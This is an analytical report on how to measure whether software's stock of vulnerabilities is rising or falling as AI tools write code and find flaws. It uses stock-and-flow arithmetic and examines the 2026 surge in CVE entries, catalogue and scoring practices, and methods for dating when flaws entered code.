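# Measuring whether software is gaining or losing vulnerabilities as AI writes more code

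## What has to be counted?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a vulnerability might let an attacker read secret data, act as an administrator without the password, or crash a server. A bug that only misaligns a button does not count.

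AI coding assistants write a growing share of new software, and some of their code has vulnerabilities. Other AI tools find vulnerabilities that people missed in existing code and draft repairs. Whether the software people run ends up with more vulnerabilities or fewer depends on which effect is larger. Nobody can measure this directly, because many vulnerabilities have not been found yet. Researchers instead have partial records (catalogues of reported vulnerabilities, repair logs, scans and reports of attacks), each of which counts something slightly different from the total number of vulnerabilities in the software people run.

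### How a flaw gets in and how it gets out

Suppose a programmer writes a web shop's search box so that it pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. Typing "lamp" brings up lamps, but an attacker who types a fragment of database language can get the list of customers. Security people call this SQL injection, after the language of the database commands. The recorded code change that first added the faulty line is its introducing commit. If reviewers and tests miss the line, the next release carries it to everyone who runs the program.

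*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026), a mathematical model of how companies cope with faster discovery of flaws, lists several sources of flaws besides new code: upgrades of third-party components, configuration drift and operating mistakes. Software can also become vulnerable without anyone changing it. Under the CVE rules, an old encryption algorithm may count as a new vulnerability once computers are fast enough to break it.

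Someone then has to find the vulnerability. Researchers read code. Fuzzers are programs that send malformed input to other programs and check whether they crash. Scanners compare code with known bad patterns and raise alerts, called findings, which may be false alarms. AI models can now help with all of this. Attackers also look for vulnerabilities, but they don't report what they find.

*AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, lists four steps in repairing a flaw in open-source software: the maintainers accept the report, they merge a fix, they ship a release that contains it, and the people downstream adopt that release. A repair can stall at any of these steps. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects. That February,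 Joe Malcolm looked up the three that Anthropic had given as examples and wrote to a security mailing list about them. None seemed to have an entry in the public catalogue, and the fixes for two had not yet appeared in a release. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers thought the flaws less important than Anthropic did.

A fix exists once the developers have changed the code, but a machine is safe from the flaw only after its owner installs the patch with the fix. Sometimes no fix is necessary. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page from the US standards agency, mentions that developers can instead remove the affected function. An owner who switches off an old server also removes all of its flaws at once.

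### The catalogues and scores

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a single entry in it, such as CVE-2020-5229, is also called a CVE. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are authorised to assign entries. Many are software makers who cover their own products; others are research groups, bug-bounty companies (which pay outsiders for reports) and national response teams. Each entry must state the type or cause of the flaw, and should do so with a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection.

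The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in every CVE entry and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST, which runs the database, used to aim to add these details to every entry. It gave up that aim on 15 April 2026 because its staff could not keep up with submissions, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in critical software, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. NVD severity data from before and after the change should therefore be treated as two different series.

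The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams. Scores run from 0 to 10 and reflect factors such as how complicated the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a monthly tally of CVE entries by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the usual bands: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0.

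Severity describes how bad an attack would be, while two other tools deal with whether attacks happen. The first is a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV); the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one and the company VulnCheck another. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for inclusion in the agency's catalogue: a CVE entry, reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw, and a clear remedy. The second tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), is a statistical model. According to CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, it produces a daily estimate of the probability that exploitation activity will show up within the next 30 days.

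Nearly all of this system depends on CVE entries, so the rules for creating them matter. CNAs should assign an entry whether or not a fix is available, so an entry records that a vulnerability was found, not that it was fixed. They should not assign one to a product that was never publicly available, so flaws in a bank's internal payment tool add nothing to the CVE count, whether or not AI wrote the code.

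### Three pools

The stock is all the vulnerabilities in software at a given moment, found or not. It divides into three pools according to how far defenders have got in dealing with them.

| Pool | State of the flaw | How a flaw leaves the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | No defender has found it | Discovery, or removal of the code |
| Found but not fixed | Defenders know of it; the code is unchanged | A fix in the code, or removal of the code |
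| Fixed but still running unpatched | A corrected version exists; machines run the old one | An installed patch, or retirement of the machine |

Discovering a flaw only moves it from the first pool to the second. When a researcher reports the hole in the web shop's search box, the shop is as open to attack as before, or more so if the report leaks. Writing a fix moves the flaw to the third pool. The flaw leaves the stock only when someone installs the fix or the code goes out of use. The outflow is the number of flaws that leave the stock each year.

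Faghani expresses the same accounting in two equations. The latent pool changes at a rate equal to introductions, minus discoveries, minus removals through rewriting, decommissioning and the like. The backlog of known flaws changes at a rate equal to discoveries that need action, minus repairs, which are limited by staff capacity. Faghani needs only two pools because the model describes a single company looking after its own systems, where repairing a flaw and installing the fix are the same act. His simulation uses synthetic data, so it can't show how large the pools really are. But the equations don't depend on the simulation, and Faghani sensibly concludes from them that an organisation should not judge an AI tool by the number of flaws it finds.

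The third pool has to be counted for software that one group writes and millions of strangers run. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) modelled the writing and installing of patches separately and found that installing them was slower. In the studies it drew on, 78% of patches existed before the public learned of the flaw, but for about half of vulnerabilities, it took around 100 days for half of the affected systems to get the patch. On a simple decay curve based on this rate, about 8% of machines would still run the flawed version after a year. The data are old and the fit is rough, but they are good enough to show that a "fixed" flaw can stay in the stock for a long time.

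The pools also differ in how visible they are. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the second pool, known flaws, as a queue that each flaw joins when it is discovered and leaves when it is patched. Tested on more than 4,000 reproducible flaws that Google's fuzzing service found in open-source projects, the model closely reproduces the length of the queue, including bursts and delays. This is possible because each known flaw has a discovery date and, eventually, a patch date. A latent flaw has neither until someone finds it.

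### The accounting

Three lines of arithmetic connect the pools to the numbers that people publish:

- next year's stock = this year's stock + inflow − outflow
- inflow = new code × vulnerability density at release
- discoveries = latent stock × yearly chance of being found

Density is the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, usually per thousand lines. If the world releases 100 million new lines a year with one vulnerability in every ten thousand, the inflow is 10,000 new vulnerabilities a year. AI can double that inflow by making code twice as flawed or by producing twice as much code of the same quality. If it halves the density but doubles the amount of code, the inflow stays the same. Studies of the quality of AI-written code therefore can't show on their own whether the inflow is rising or falling. Before coding assistants were common, *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) made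 the related point that fixing flaws may be worth little when a team changes its code too fast, because new flaws go in faster than old ones come out.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the stock is 100,000 flaws, the inflow is 10,000 a year, and each flaw has a 10% chance of being found in a given year. In this example, owners fix every discovered flaw within the year, so the whole stock is latent, and a new flaw can first be found in the year after its release. Discoveries then equal the inflow, at 10,000 a year, and both the stock and the number of discoveries stay the same from year to year.

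Then AI tools raise each vulnerability's yearly chance of being found to 40%. Meanwhile, AI coding may have left the inflow of new vulnerabilities at 10,000, doubled it, or multiplied it by six.

| Yearly inflow | Found in year 1 | Stock after year 1 | Found in year 2 | Stock after year 2 | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 28,000 | 52,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 | 68,000 | 50,000 |
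| 60,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 48,000 | 132,000 | 150,000 |

Discoveries quadruple to 40,000 in the first year in every case, so that number alone cannot show whether software is rapidly getting cleaner or getting worse. As the third line of the arithmetic shows, first-year discoveries depend on the old stock of vulnerabilities and the new chance of finding them, not on the inflow. Real counts have also roughly quadrupled, from 4,235 CVE entries in October 2025 to 17,004 in October 2026 by Epoch AI's tally. On their own, these counts are compatible with any row of the table.

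In the second year, discoveries fall to 28,000 and 32,000 in the two cases where the stock is shrinking, and rise to 48,000 where it is growing. But whether discoveries rise or fall is a reliable sign of what the stock is doing only if the chance of discovery stays constant, and there is little reason to expect that while AI tools improve every few months. If the chance in the first case rises again in the third year, from 40% to 60%, discoveries increase from 28,000 to 31,200 even though the stock has dropped from 70,000 to 52,000.

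If the chance of discovery does hold steady, the number of flaws found per year eventually matches the number added per year, because every flaw is found sooner or later. The stock of remaining flaws settles at the number added per year divided by the yearly chance of discovery. In the example, the gap between the stock and that level shrinks by 40% a year. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, while the tools work through a large stock of old flaws, from a lasting floor that depends on how many new flaws keep arriving.

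In the middle row, discoveries settle at 20,000 a year, twice what they were before AI, while the stock settles at 50,000, half of what it was. Software can therefore be permanently safer even if the count of reported vulnerabilities stays permanently higher, because the long-run count measures the inflow, not the stock.

Much of this depends on every discovered flaw being fixed and patched within the year. Suppose instead that maintainers and owners can deal with only 15,000 flaws a year. With an inflow of 20,000, the first year still ends with 80,000 latent flaws, but another 25,000 are now in the second and third pools, known and still exploitable. The total stock has risen to 105,000, whereas with unlimited repair it would have fallen to 80,000. The number of discoveries is 40,000 in both cases.

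The example also gives every flaw the same chance of being found, which is certainly wrong. Lohn and Jackson describe discovery rates that start high and fall off along a long tail, because searchers find the easy flaws first. The number of flaws found can therefore drop steeply while many hard-to-find ones remain. The stock of 100,000 may be the most optimistic assumption. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) sees no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. If Spring is right, even 40,000 discoveries a year would barely reduce the supply.

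### Rising, or higher than without AI?

People who ask whether AI is making software less secure may have either of two questions in mind, and the answers can differ. One is whether the stock of vulnerabilities grows from year to year. The other is whether the stock is larger than it would have been without AI.

The stock of vulnerabilities can rise over a year and still end up smaller than it would have been without AI. If the software industry was expanding anyway, the inflow without AI might have risen to 30,000 while the chance of discovery stayed at 10%. A stock of 100,000 would then have reached 120,000 after a year. If the inflow with AI is 45,000 and the chance of discovery is 40%, the stock reaches only 105,000. The stock can also fall and still be larger than it would have been without AI. If a move to safer programming languages would have cut the inflow to 6,000, with the chance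 of discovery still at 10%, the stock without AI would have fallen from 100,000 to 96,000. With AI, an inflow of 18,000 and a 20% chance of discovery would bring it down only to 98,000.

"Without AI" is itself ambiguous, since one can take away the coding tools, the finding tools or both. Here is the level at which the stock would settle in the earlier example, on the assumption that AI coding raised the inflow from 10,000 to 60,000 and AI finding raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%:

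| | No AI finding | AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| No AI coding | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| AI coding | 600,000 | 150,000 |

A critic can say that AI has raised the stock of vulnerabilities by half, from 100,000 to 150,000. A vendor of finding tools can say that AI has cut it by three quarters, from 600,000 to 150,000. Someone who wants to ban coding assistants but keep the finding tools can point to 25,000. All three have the arithmetic right, but they compare the present stock with different alternatives: no AI at all, AI that writes code but doesn't find vulnerabilities, and AI that finds vulnerabilities but doesn't write code.

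The two questions also need different evidence. A trend can be measured by counting the same stock of vulnerabilities at two dates. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI tools, so estimating the counterfactual requires a comparison group, such as similar projects that adopted the tools later or not at all. Good evidence on whether a tool adds flaws to the projects that use it may not show whether the overall stock is growing or shrinking, and good evidence on the overall stock may not show the tool's effect.

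### Four units of account

This report has so far used the raw count, which counts every flaw as one. It is the simplest unit and the one in most headlines, but it depends on how flaws are recorded. When the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning CVE entries to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions, and Epoch AI warns that this increased the figures for 2024 and 2025. The CVE Program also allows only one entry for a flaw in code that several products share, so a flaw in a component used by a thousand products counts the same as a flaw in an obscure plug-in.

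A severity-weighted count gives critical flaws more weight than trivial ones, or drops flaws below some CVSS score. This helps if AI tools mostly report minor flaws, or if AI-written code mostly contains them. But how many medium flaws equal one critical flaw is a matter of taste, and the share of entries with a usable score changes over time. Epoch AI counted 942 of 1,986 new entries without one in January 2022, and 867 of 17,004 in October 2026. Some of the growth in "high" and "critical" entries between those dates comes from scoring a larger share of entries.

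Exploitable flaws are those that an attacker could really use in the software as people run it. Many flaws are not exploitable, because no outside input reaches the faulty line or another defence blocks the attack. Nobody has a list of exploitable flaws, so analysts instead count flaws that attackers have exploited or probably will, which is a narrower group. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that a rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more covers over half of all published entries, and that only a small part of that work goes to flaws that attackers will use. The company builds EPSS and has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is wide. Its *Introducing EPSS Version 4* reported signs of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, when about 239,000 entries had a severity score, or roughly one in twenty. The count also depends on what qualifies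 as "exploited". CISA uses a stricter standard, and one copy of its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has 1,371 entries in all.

The last unit counts each flaw once for every machine exposed to it. It is the only one of the four that shows patching as it happens. If a flaw affects a million computers, the total drops by one with each installation of the patch, while a raw count still includes the flaw until the last owner has installed it.

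The choice of unit can reverse the answer. Suppose AI assistants help people write a thousand small applications, each with one new flaw and 50 installations. Meanwhile, an AI tool finds one flaw in an operating-system component on 100 million machines, and all the owners install the patch. The raw stock of flaws rises by 999, but exposure, which counts each flaw once per installation, falls by 99.95 million. Exposure is also the unit with the least data, because a CVE entry has to include an affected product but not the number of machines that run it.

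## What does the 2026 rise in reported vulnerabilities show?

The number of new CVE entries per month quadrupled in a year, and about 90% of the increase came after April 2026. In Epoch AI's tally as of 21 November, the monthly figure was almost the same in January 2026 as in October 2025, and it rose every month from May.

| Month | All entries | High or critical | Critical only |
|---|---|---|---|
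| October 2025 | 4,235 | 1,718 | 304 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 420 |
| April 2026 | 5,650 | 2,561 | 557 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 | 928 |
| July 2026 | 9,757 | 5,422 | 1,313 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 | 1,814 |
| September 2026 | 14,924 | 7,749 | 1,557 |
| October 2026 | 17,004 | 8,491 | 1,610 |

By 21 November the months of 2026 added up to 100,928 entries, against 47,801 for the whole of 2025.

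CVE counts were already growing fast before 2026. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 14,287 entries for 2020, and the yearly total grew by an average of 27% a year from then to 2025. The count for January to April 2026 was also 27% higher than a year earlier, but the count for May to October was 2.9 times the count for the same months of 2025. The increase that needs explaining therefore began around May, and some of the most-quoted analysis of the 2026 rise covers only January to April.

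The number of entries can rise even if software doesn't contain more flaws and people don't find more of them. A flaw that someone finds becomes an entry only if a CNA catalogues it, and CNAs differ in how many flaws they put into one entry. If researchers find twice as many flaws and CNAs catalogue twice the share of them, the number of entries quadruples with no change in the software.

### Microsoft's monthly releases

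Microsoft is a useful single case because it has assigned entries for its own products for years and releases most of its fixes on one fixed day a month. Its July release, with 622 fixes, was the largest in the company's history at the time, according to Clubic (2026). Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that September's release fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, about ten times the normal load, and that October's fixed more than 1,400. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Krebs that October's total exceeded that of all of 2020, the previous record year, when Microsoft patched 1,261 flaws. November's release again fixed more than a thousand.

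If each fix has one CVE entry, Microsoft's October release accounted for about 8% of that month's entries worldwide and about a tenth of the rise since October 2025. That is a large share for one company, but most of the rise came from elsewhere.

These entries came with new patches, so they aren't old public reports that only recently received numbers. Microsoft credits large language models for the high volume. It sells AI products, so it has a reason to say this, but it is hard to think of another cause that would multiply the fixes by ten or more within a few months. The totals don't rule out that part of the increase comes from Microsoft now giving separate entries to flaws that its own staff would once have fixed without announcing them.

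### January to April: filling gaps in the catalogue

*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) breaks down the January to April entries by the CNA that assigned them. Jerry Gamblin is a vulnerability researcher who helps write the yearly CVE forecast of FIRST, the association that owns CVSS.

| CNA | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (advisories for open-source projects) | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
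| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack (WordPress plug-ins) | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub publishes security advisories for the projects it hosts. Gamblin attributes most of GitHub's jump to a larger staff and a campaign to give CVE numbers to the many older advisories that had only GitHub's own identifier. VulnCheck is a CNA of last resort, which means it numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed. Together the two organisations added 4,339 entries. The whole catalogue grew by 4,324 over the same months on Epoch AI's figures, so the gains and losses of all the other CNAs nearly cancelled out.

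Gamblin concludes that the CVE catalogue is covering more of the flaws people already knew about, and that software did not suddenly become less secure. This is plausible because CVE has had large gaps before. Jericho's *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* describes a commercial database that had collected 8,822 vulnerabilities for 2012 by January 2013. CVE covered 4,765 of them, or 54%. Adding the rest could have nearly doubled CVE's count for 2012 without anyone finding a new flaw.

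But Gamblin does not say how many of GitHub's 4,313 entries were backfilled and how many described new discoveries, and GitHub's own account points toward new discoveries. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli wrote that the number of reporters and the number of projects they reported on had both more than doubled, and that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. Backfilling old advisories would not bring in new reporters. However, a report isn't a confirmed flaw, and Cyber Daily describes the disclosures of early 2026 as largely "AI slop". GitHub's entries probably include both backfilled advisories and new discoveries, in unknown proportions.

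The net change also hides real increases and shifts in who publishes entries. MITRE, which assigns entries when a product has no CNA of its own, published fewer because more vendors now number their own flaws, so those entries moved to other rows of the table. Patchstack's drop of 1,391 offset real increases at Chrome and Mozilla, but one company publishing fewer entries doesn't mean that WordPress plug-ins got safer.

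### Two February forecasts

Gamblin's headline finding, that entries ran 46% above FIRST's February forecast, has been widely repeated. It is misleading because two different figures are called "the February forecast".

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST's press release, carried by DRJ as *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026), also gives about 59,000. The twelve monthly predictions in Gamblin's table add up to 43,757, and he doesn't explain why this is so much lower than the published median.

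The monthly predictions are a strange baseline because they add up to less than the 2025 total, even though FIRST's Éireann Leverett told Computer Weekly that the method assumed a rise was more likely than a fall (*CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). For January to April, the monthly series predicted 13,873 entries, about 2,070 fewer than the CVE Program published in those months of 2025. Nearly a third of the "excess" of 6,420 entries would therefore have appeared even if publication had only matched the previous year's level.

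Spread evenly over the year, the published median forecast of 59,427 entries would mean 19,809 by the end of April. Gamblin counted 20,293, which is 2% more. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives both this median and a figure of 46.3% above forecast, so a reader could easily assume that the 46.3% is measured against the median. It is measured against a different forecast, and the published median is the better one to use.

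Neither version stayed useful for long. In May, Gamblin raised his projection for the year to 65,632 entries, including 5,784 in October, but about three times that many arrived that month. He had warned that the real figures might be lower than projected if GitHub finished its backfilling. Two more months at October's rate would bring the 2026 total to about 122,800, above the top of FIRST's very wide interval.

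### Can backfilling explain the months after April?

The 2026 rise mostly doesn't come from GitHub's backfilling for other people's projects or VulnCheck's numbering of unclaimed flaws. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity entries of 21 large vendors and projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Linux and Mozilla. Neither practice can have raised these figures, because GitHub is in the group only for its own products and VulnCheck isn't in it.

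The 21 organisations had never published more than about 490 high and critical entries in a month before 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find vulnerabilities by itself. They published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July.

High and critical entries from all CNAs rose from 2,926 in March to 5,422 in July, an increase of about 2,500. The 21 organisations published at most 490 of the March entries, so they must have contributed at least 2,000 of the increase, or roughly four fifths. This fraction is approximate because the two sets of figures come from different dates and Epoch AI revises its severity data, but a moderate error would not make backfilling the main explanation. Backfilling could still matter for low and medium entries, which Epoch AI's analysis leaves out.

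The size of the rise is also hard to explain by backfilling. Gamblin expected GitHub to publish 7,773 entries and VulnCheck 3,027 from May to December, a total of 10,800 over eight months. But October 2026 alone had 12,769 more entries than October 2025.

Epoch AI's analysis of the 21 organisations ends in July, and the monthly total grew by another 7,200 by October. Microsoft accounts for about 800 of that increase. Without a similar breakdown for the later months, we can't rule out that another CNA started a large cataloguing campaign in the autumn.

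### How much of the rise is due to AI?

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, told The Register in November that AI-driven research was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Clubic's report of the same interview makes a stronger claim, that researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI. The 2026 total is more than double that of 2025, so AI could be behind most of the increase but only a third of all entries.

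VulnCheck's own tally is much smaller. Its report on the first half of 2026 attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The catalogue gained 34,904 entries in those six months, 11,314 more than in the first half of 2025. By this count, AI helped find 3% of the entries and could explain at most 9% of the increase.

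The gap between 9% and "a majority" is partly a matter of timing, since the steepest growth came after June. VulnCheck's tally is also a minimum. Its researcher Patrick Garrity built it from his own record of flaws reported through Anthropic's programme for partner companies and from data collected by a project at Berkeley, so he could easily miss a flaw that someone found with another tool and reported without mentioning the tool. Chrome's disclosures, for example, had risen by 563% when VulnCheck wrote about them in May, and VulnCheck suspected AI tools but had no concrete confirmation of which ones Google had used. Microsoft had passed 4,000 fixes for the year by October, compared with about 1,000 in ten normal months. If Microsoft is right about the cause, its fixes above the normal number are nearly three times VulnCheck's whole tally for the first half.

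Bressers may well be right about the months since May, but neither Cornelißen nor Clubic gives a count supporting his claim. The case for it rests on timing and on the weakness of other explanations. Large vendors that had numbered their own flaws for years published five times their previous record within months of AI companies giving trusted partners access to models that could search code. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery.

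Epoch AI suggests that some of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. If a company hears about Mythos and assigns fifty engineers to review its code, they will find flaws even if they don't use a model. Whether the cause is human interest or AI tools, existing flaws are now more likely to be found. But the human interest may fade, while inexpensive tools for searching code will remain available.

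A third possible cause is that there are more flaws to find. Trend Micro (2026) mentions this alongside AI discovery and better cataloguing, on the grounds that AI agents write more code and more code has more bugs. Gamblin dismisses the idea that software defects rose by 46% in four months. He's surely right, but he relies on common sense rather than a measurement. A CVE total can't settle the matter because it counts a flaw that a programmer introduced in 2009 the same as one that an AI assistant introduced last month.

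### Changes in how the records are kept

Even a perfect breakdown by CNA would leave the problem that the CVE series hasn't measured the same thing throughout.

The largest break in the data came in February 2024, when Linux became a CNA and began numbering its own flaws. Trend Micro reports more than 5,800 entries from Linux and says that Linux numbers nearly every bug fix, even when nobody has shown that the bug affects security. The yearly total of all entries grew by 15% in 2023 and by 40% in 2024, and Linux is part of the reason for the faster growth. The change affects comparisons of 2026 with 2023, but not with 2025, because Linux was already numbering its own flaws by then.

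Unlike Linux, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has far fewer CVE entries than security fixes. Cyber Daily reports 61 security fixes for Firefox in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, a total of 560 in three months. Gamblin's table lists 176 CVE entries for Mozilla over four months. Either one entry often covers several fixes or many fixes get no entry. If Mozilla numbered its fixes as Linux does, it would have at least three times as many entries for the same bugs. So it makes no sense to compare the security of Firefox and Linux by counting their entries.

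The number of CNAs is growing too. *CVE Announce* (2026), the CVE Program's newsletter, reported in May that more than 500 organisations now take part, including 23 new ones. When a vendor becomes a CNA, it numbers some flaws that would have received an entry from MITRE anyway, and others that would have gone unnumbered because nobody outside the company would have requested an entry.

Epoch AI and Gamblin both count entries by publication date, and CNAs publish in batches, so the counts also depend on when batches are released. On 25 March 2026 the catalogue gained 619 entries, against an average of about 190 a day that month, because Patchstack, Linux and Apple all released batches that day. Monthly totals smooth out only some of this. Epoch AI has 3,009 entries for November 2025 and 5,432 for December, so the rise to October 2026 looks much larger with November as the baseline (5.7 times)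 than with December (3.1 times).

Vulnerabilities are also published after they are discovered, sometimes long after. By 22 May Anthropic claimed that Mythos had helped to identify more than ten thousand serious bugs, and not all of them were public. The autumn totals therefore include bugs found in spring and summer, and the count may keep rising for a while even if the searching slows down. The recorded dates can also change. The CVE Program finished standardising the dates of its historical records in spring 2026, so data downloaded before then may place the same entry in a different month from data downloaded since.

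Past totals change as well. The commercial database that Jericho describes listed 8,822 vulnerabilities for 2012 at the end of that year and 10,856 nearly eight years later, because its staff kept finding old disclosures in changelogs and bug trackers. Epoch AI raised its pre-Mythos record for the 21 organisations from about 440 to about 490 after CNAs amended their entries. At least four totals for 2025 are in circulation: 47,801 from Epoch AI's monthly counts, 48,150 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, 48,185 in Trend Micro's article and 49,972 from FIRST. They differ by less than 5%, which hardly affects the evidence for a fourfold rise but could cast doubt on a 5% rise.

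The count for the current month is the least reliable. Before September was over, SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026), a security company's online dashboard, showed 6,735 entries for the month, a drop of 36% from August. Epoch AI's later figure for September is 14,924, a rise of 22%.

NIST still lists every CVE entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), so its 2026 change does not affect the number of entries. When adding details to entries, it now gives priority to exploited flaws, critical software and software that the federal government uses, according to AlgeriaTech. NIST also gave up on the backlog that had been building since early 2024, and marked the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 "Not Scheduled". NVD data on how severe flaws are and which products have them now has good coverage of those three groups and patchy coverage of everything else. The change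 affects Epoch AI's severity figures less, because they use the CNA's score where there is one and third-party scores only where it is missing.

The number of reported vulnerabilities depends partly on where researchers look. They search software that interests them or that they are paid to examine, so unpopular products can have few reported flaws because nobody has checked them. Projects can also change how many reports they attract. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, closed its bug-bounty programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team, according to Clubic. If fewer people search curl for flaws as a result, its count will fall even though curl is no safer.

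### Are the new entries less severe?

The rise would matter less if the extra entries were mostly trivial, as Trend Micro suggests. It reported that the share of critical entries fell from about 13% in 2024 to about 7% in 2025, and it expected the share to keep falling in 2026.

Epoch AI's table shows nothing like that. Critical entries made up 9.5% of the total in 2024, dipped to 8.3% in 2025 and rose to 11.2% from January to October 2026. AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) independently counted 2,317 critical flaws among 20,701 new entries in the second quarter, which is also 11.2%. The number of critical entries grew more than fivefold between October 2025 and October 2026, while the total grew fourfold.

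Trend Micro took its percentages from the security company Zafran, which used NVD data, and missing scores may explain the difference. Suppose one flaw in ten is critical, but the database has scored only 70% of its entries. An analyst who divides the number scored as critical by the number of all entries would get 7% instead of 10%. Zafran found that the NVD had fully analysed only about 28% of 2025's new entries.

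That 28% conflicts with NIST's own count. NIST says it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, almost nine tenths of a year's new entries. Some of these were presumably older entries from the backlog, and Zafran may have a stricter definition of "fully analysed", but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 28,000. Epoch AI's figures are safer to use for the critical share because they depend less on how far NIST had got with its analysis.

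Severity ratings also have a weakness, because vendors mostly grade their own flaws. The rise from 8.3% to 11.2% could mean that AI tools are good at finding serious flaws, that people report serious flaws first, or that the fastest-growing CNAs grade more harshly. These data show no sign that a surge in trivial entries caused the 2026 rise.

### What never gets a CVE entry

The rule that keeps a bank's internal payment tool out of the catalogue also excludes programs that people have an AI assistant write for a single purpose and then throw away. This kind of software is growing fast. FIRST calls it "ephemeral software" in its mid-year update and expects many of its flaws never to appear in CVE, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). For example, if a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for an app to track deliveries and the app lets strangers read the customer list, there is no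 vendor to notify, no version number to cite and nobody else to warn.

CVE data covers cloud services only partly. When a company fixes a flaw in software that runs only on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install, so it has little practical reason to publish a CVE entry. Some companies do so anyway. Microsoft, for example, decided in 2024 to publish entries for critical flaws in its cloud services. The CVE data doesn't show how many other cloud flaws providers fix without publishing an entry.

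Because of these gaps, the CVE count captures the flaws that AI finds much better than the flaws that AI adds. AI tools that search for flaws have had their most visible successes in widely used products such as Windows and Firefox, whose makers are CNAs and can assign CVE IDs to the flaws found there. AI coding tools work on those products too, but they also produce in-house systems and throwaway apps, which the catalogue leaves out. The count would barely rise even if millions of small private apps became full of security holes.

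## Are the reported vulnerabilities old or new?

If the flaws reported in 2026 have mostly been in the code since 2009, the rise in reports shows that people are searching better. If programmers added most of them last year, they may be introducing flaws faster than before, and AI coding tools may be one reason. A CVE entry usually doesn't record when the flaw entered the code, so researchers have to work it out from the project's history.

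### Tracing a flaw to its source

Most projects keep their code in a version-control system, which records every change and its date. Researchers date a vulnerability by working backwards from its repair. Suppose that in 2026 a programmer fixes the web shop's search box by replacing the line that pasted customers' text into a database command. The version-control system can show which commit last changed the old line. If that commit dates from 2019, the flaw is about seven years old.

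Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller automated this procedure in 2005, and it is now called SZZ after them. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) explains that the method first finds fixes by matching commits to reports in a bug tracker, then looks for the commits that introduced the flaws. A computer can do this for thousands of flaws, but it often picks the wrong commit.

One common cause of misdating is tidying. If a programmer wrote a faulty line in 2019 and a colleague renamed a variable in it in 2023, the history shows 2023 as the last change, and the flaw looks four years younger than it is. Some versions of SZZ therefore ignore commits that only restructure code, but this discards the correct commit when a programmer added the flaw while restructuring. Similar errors occur when a commit combines a fix with changes to lines unrelated to the flaw.

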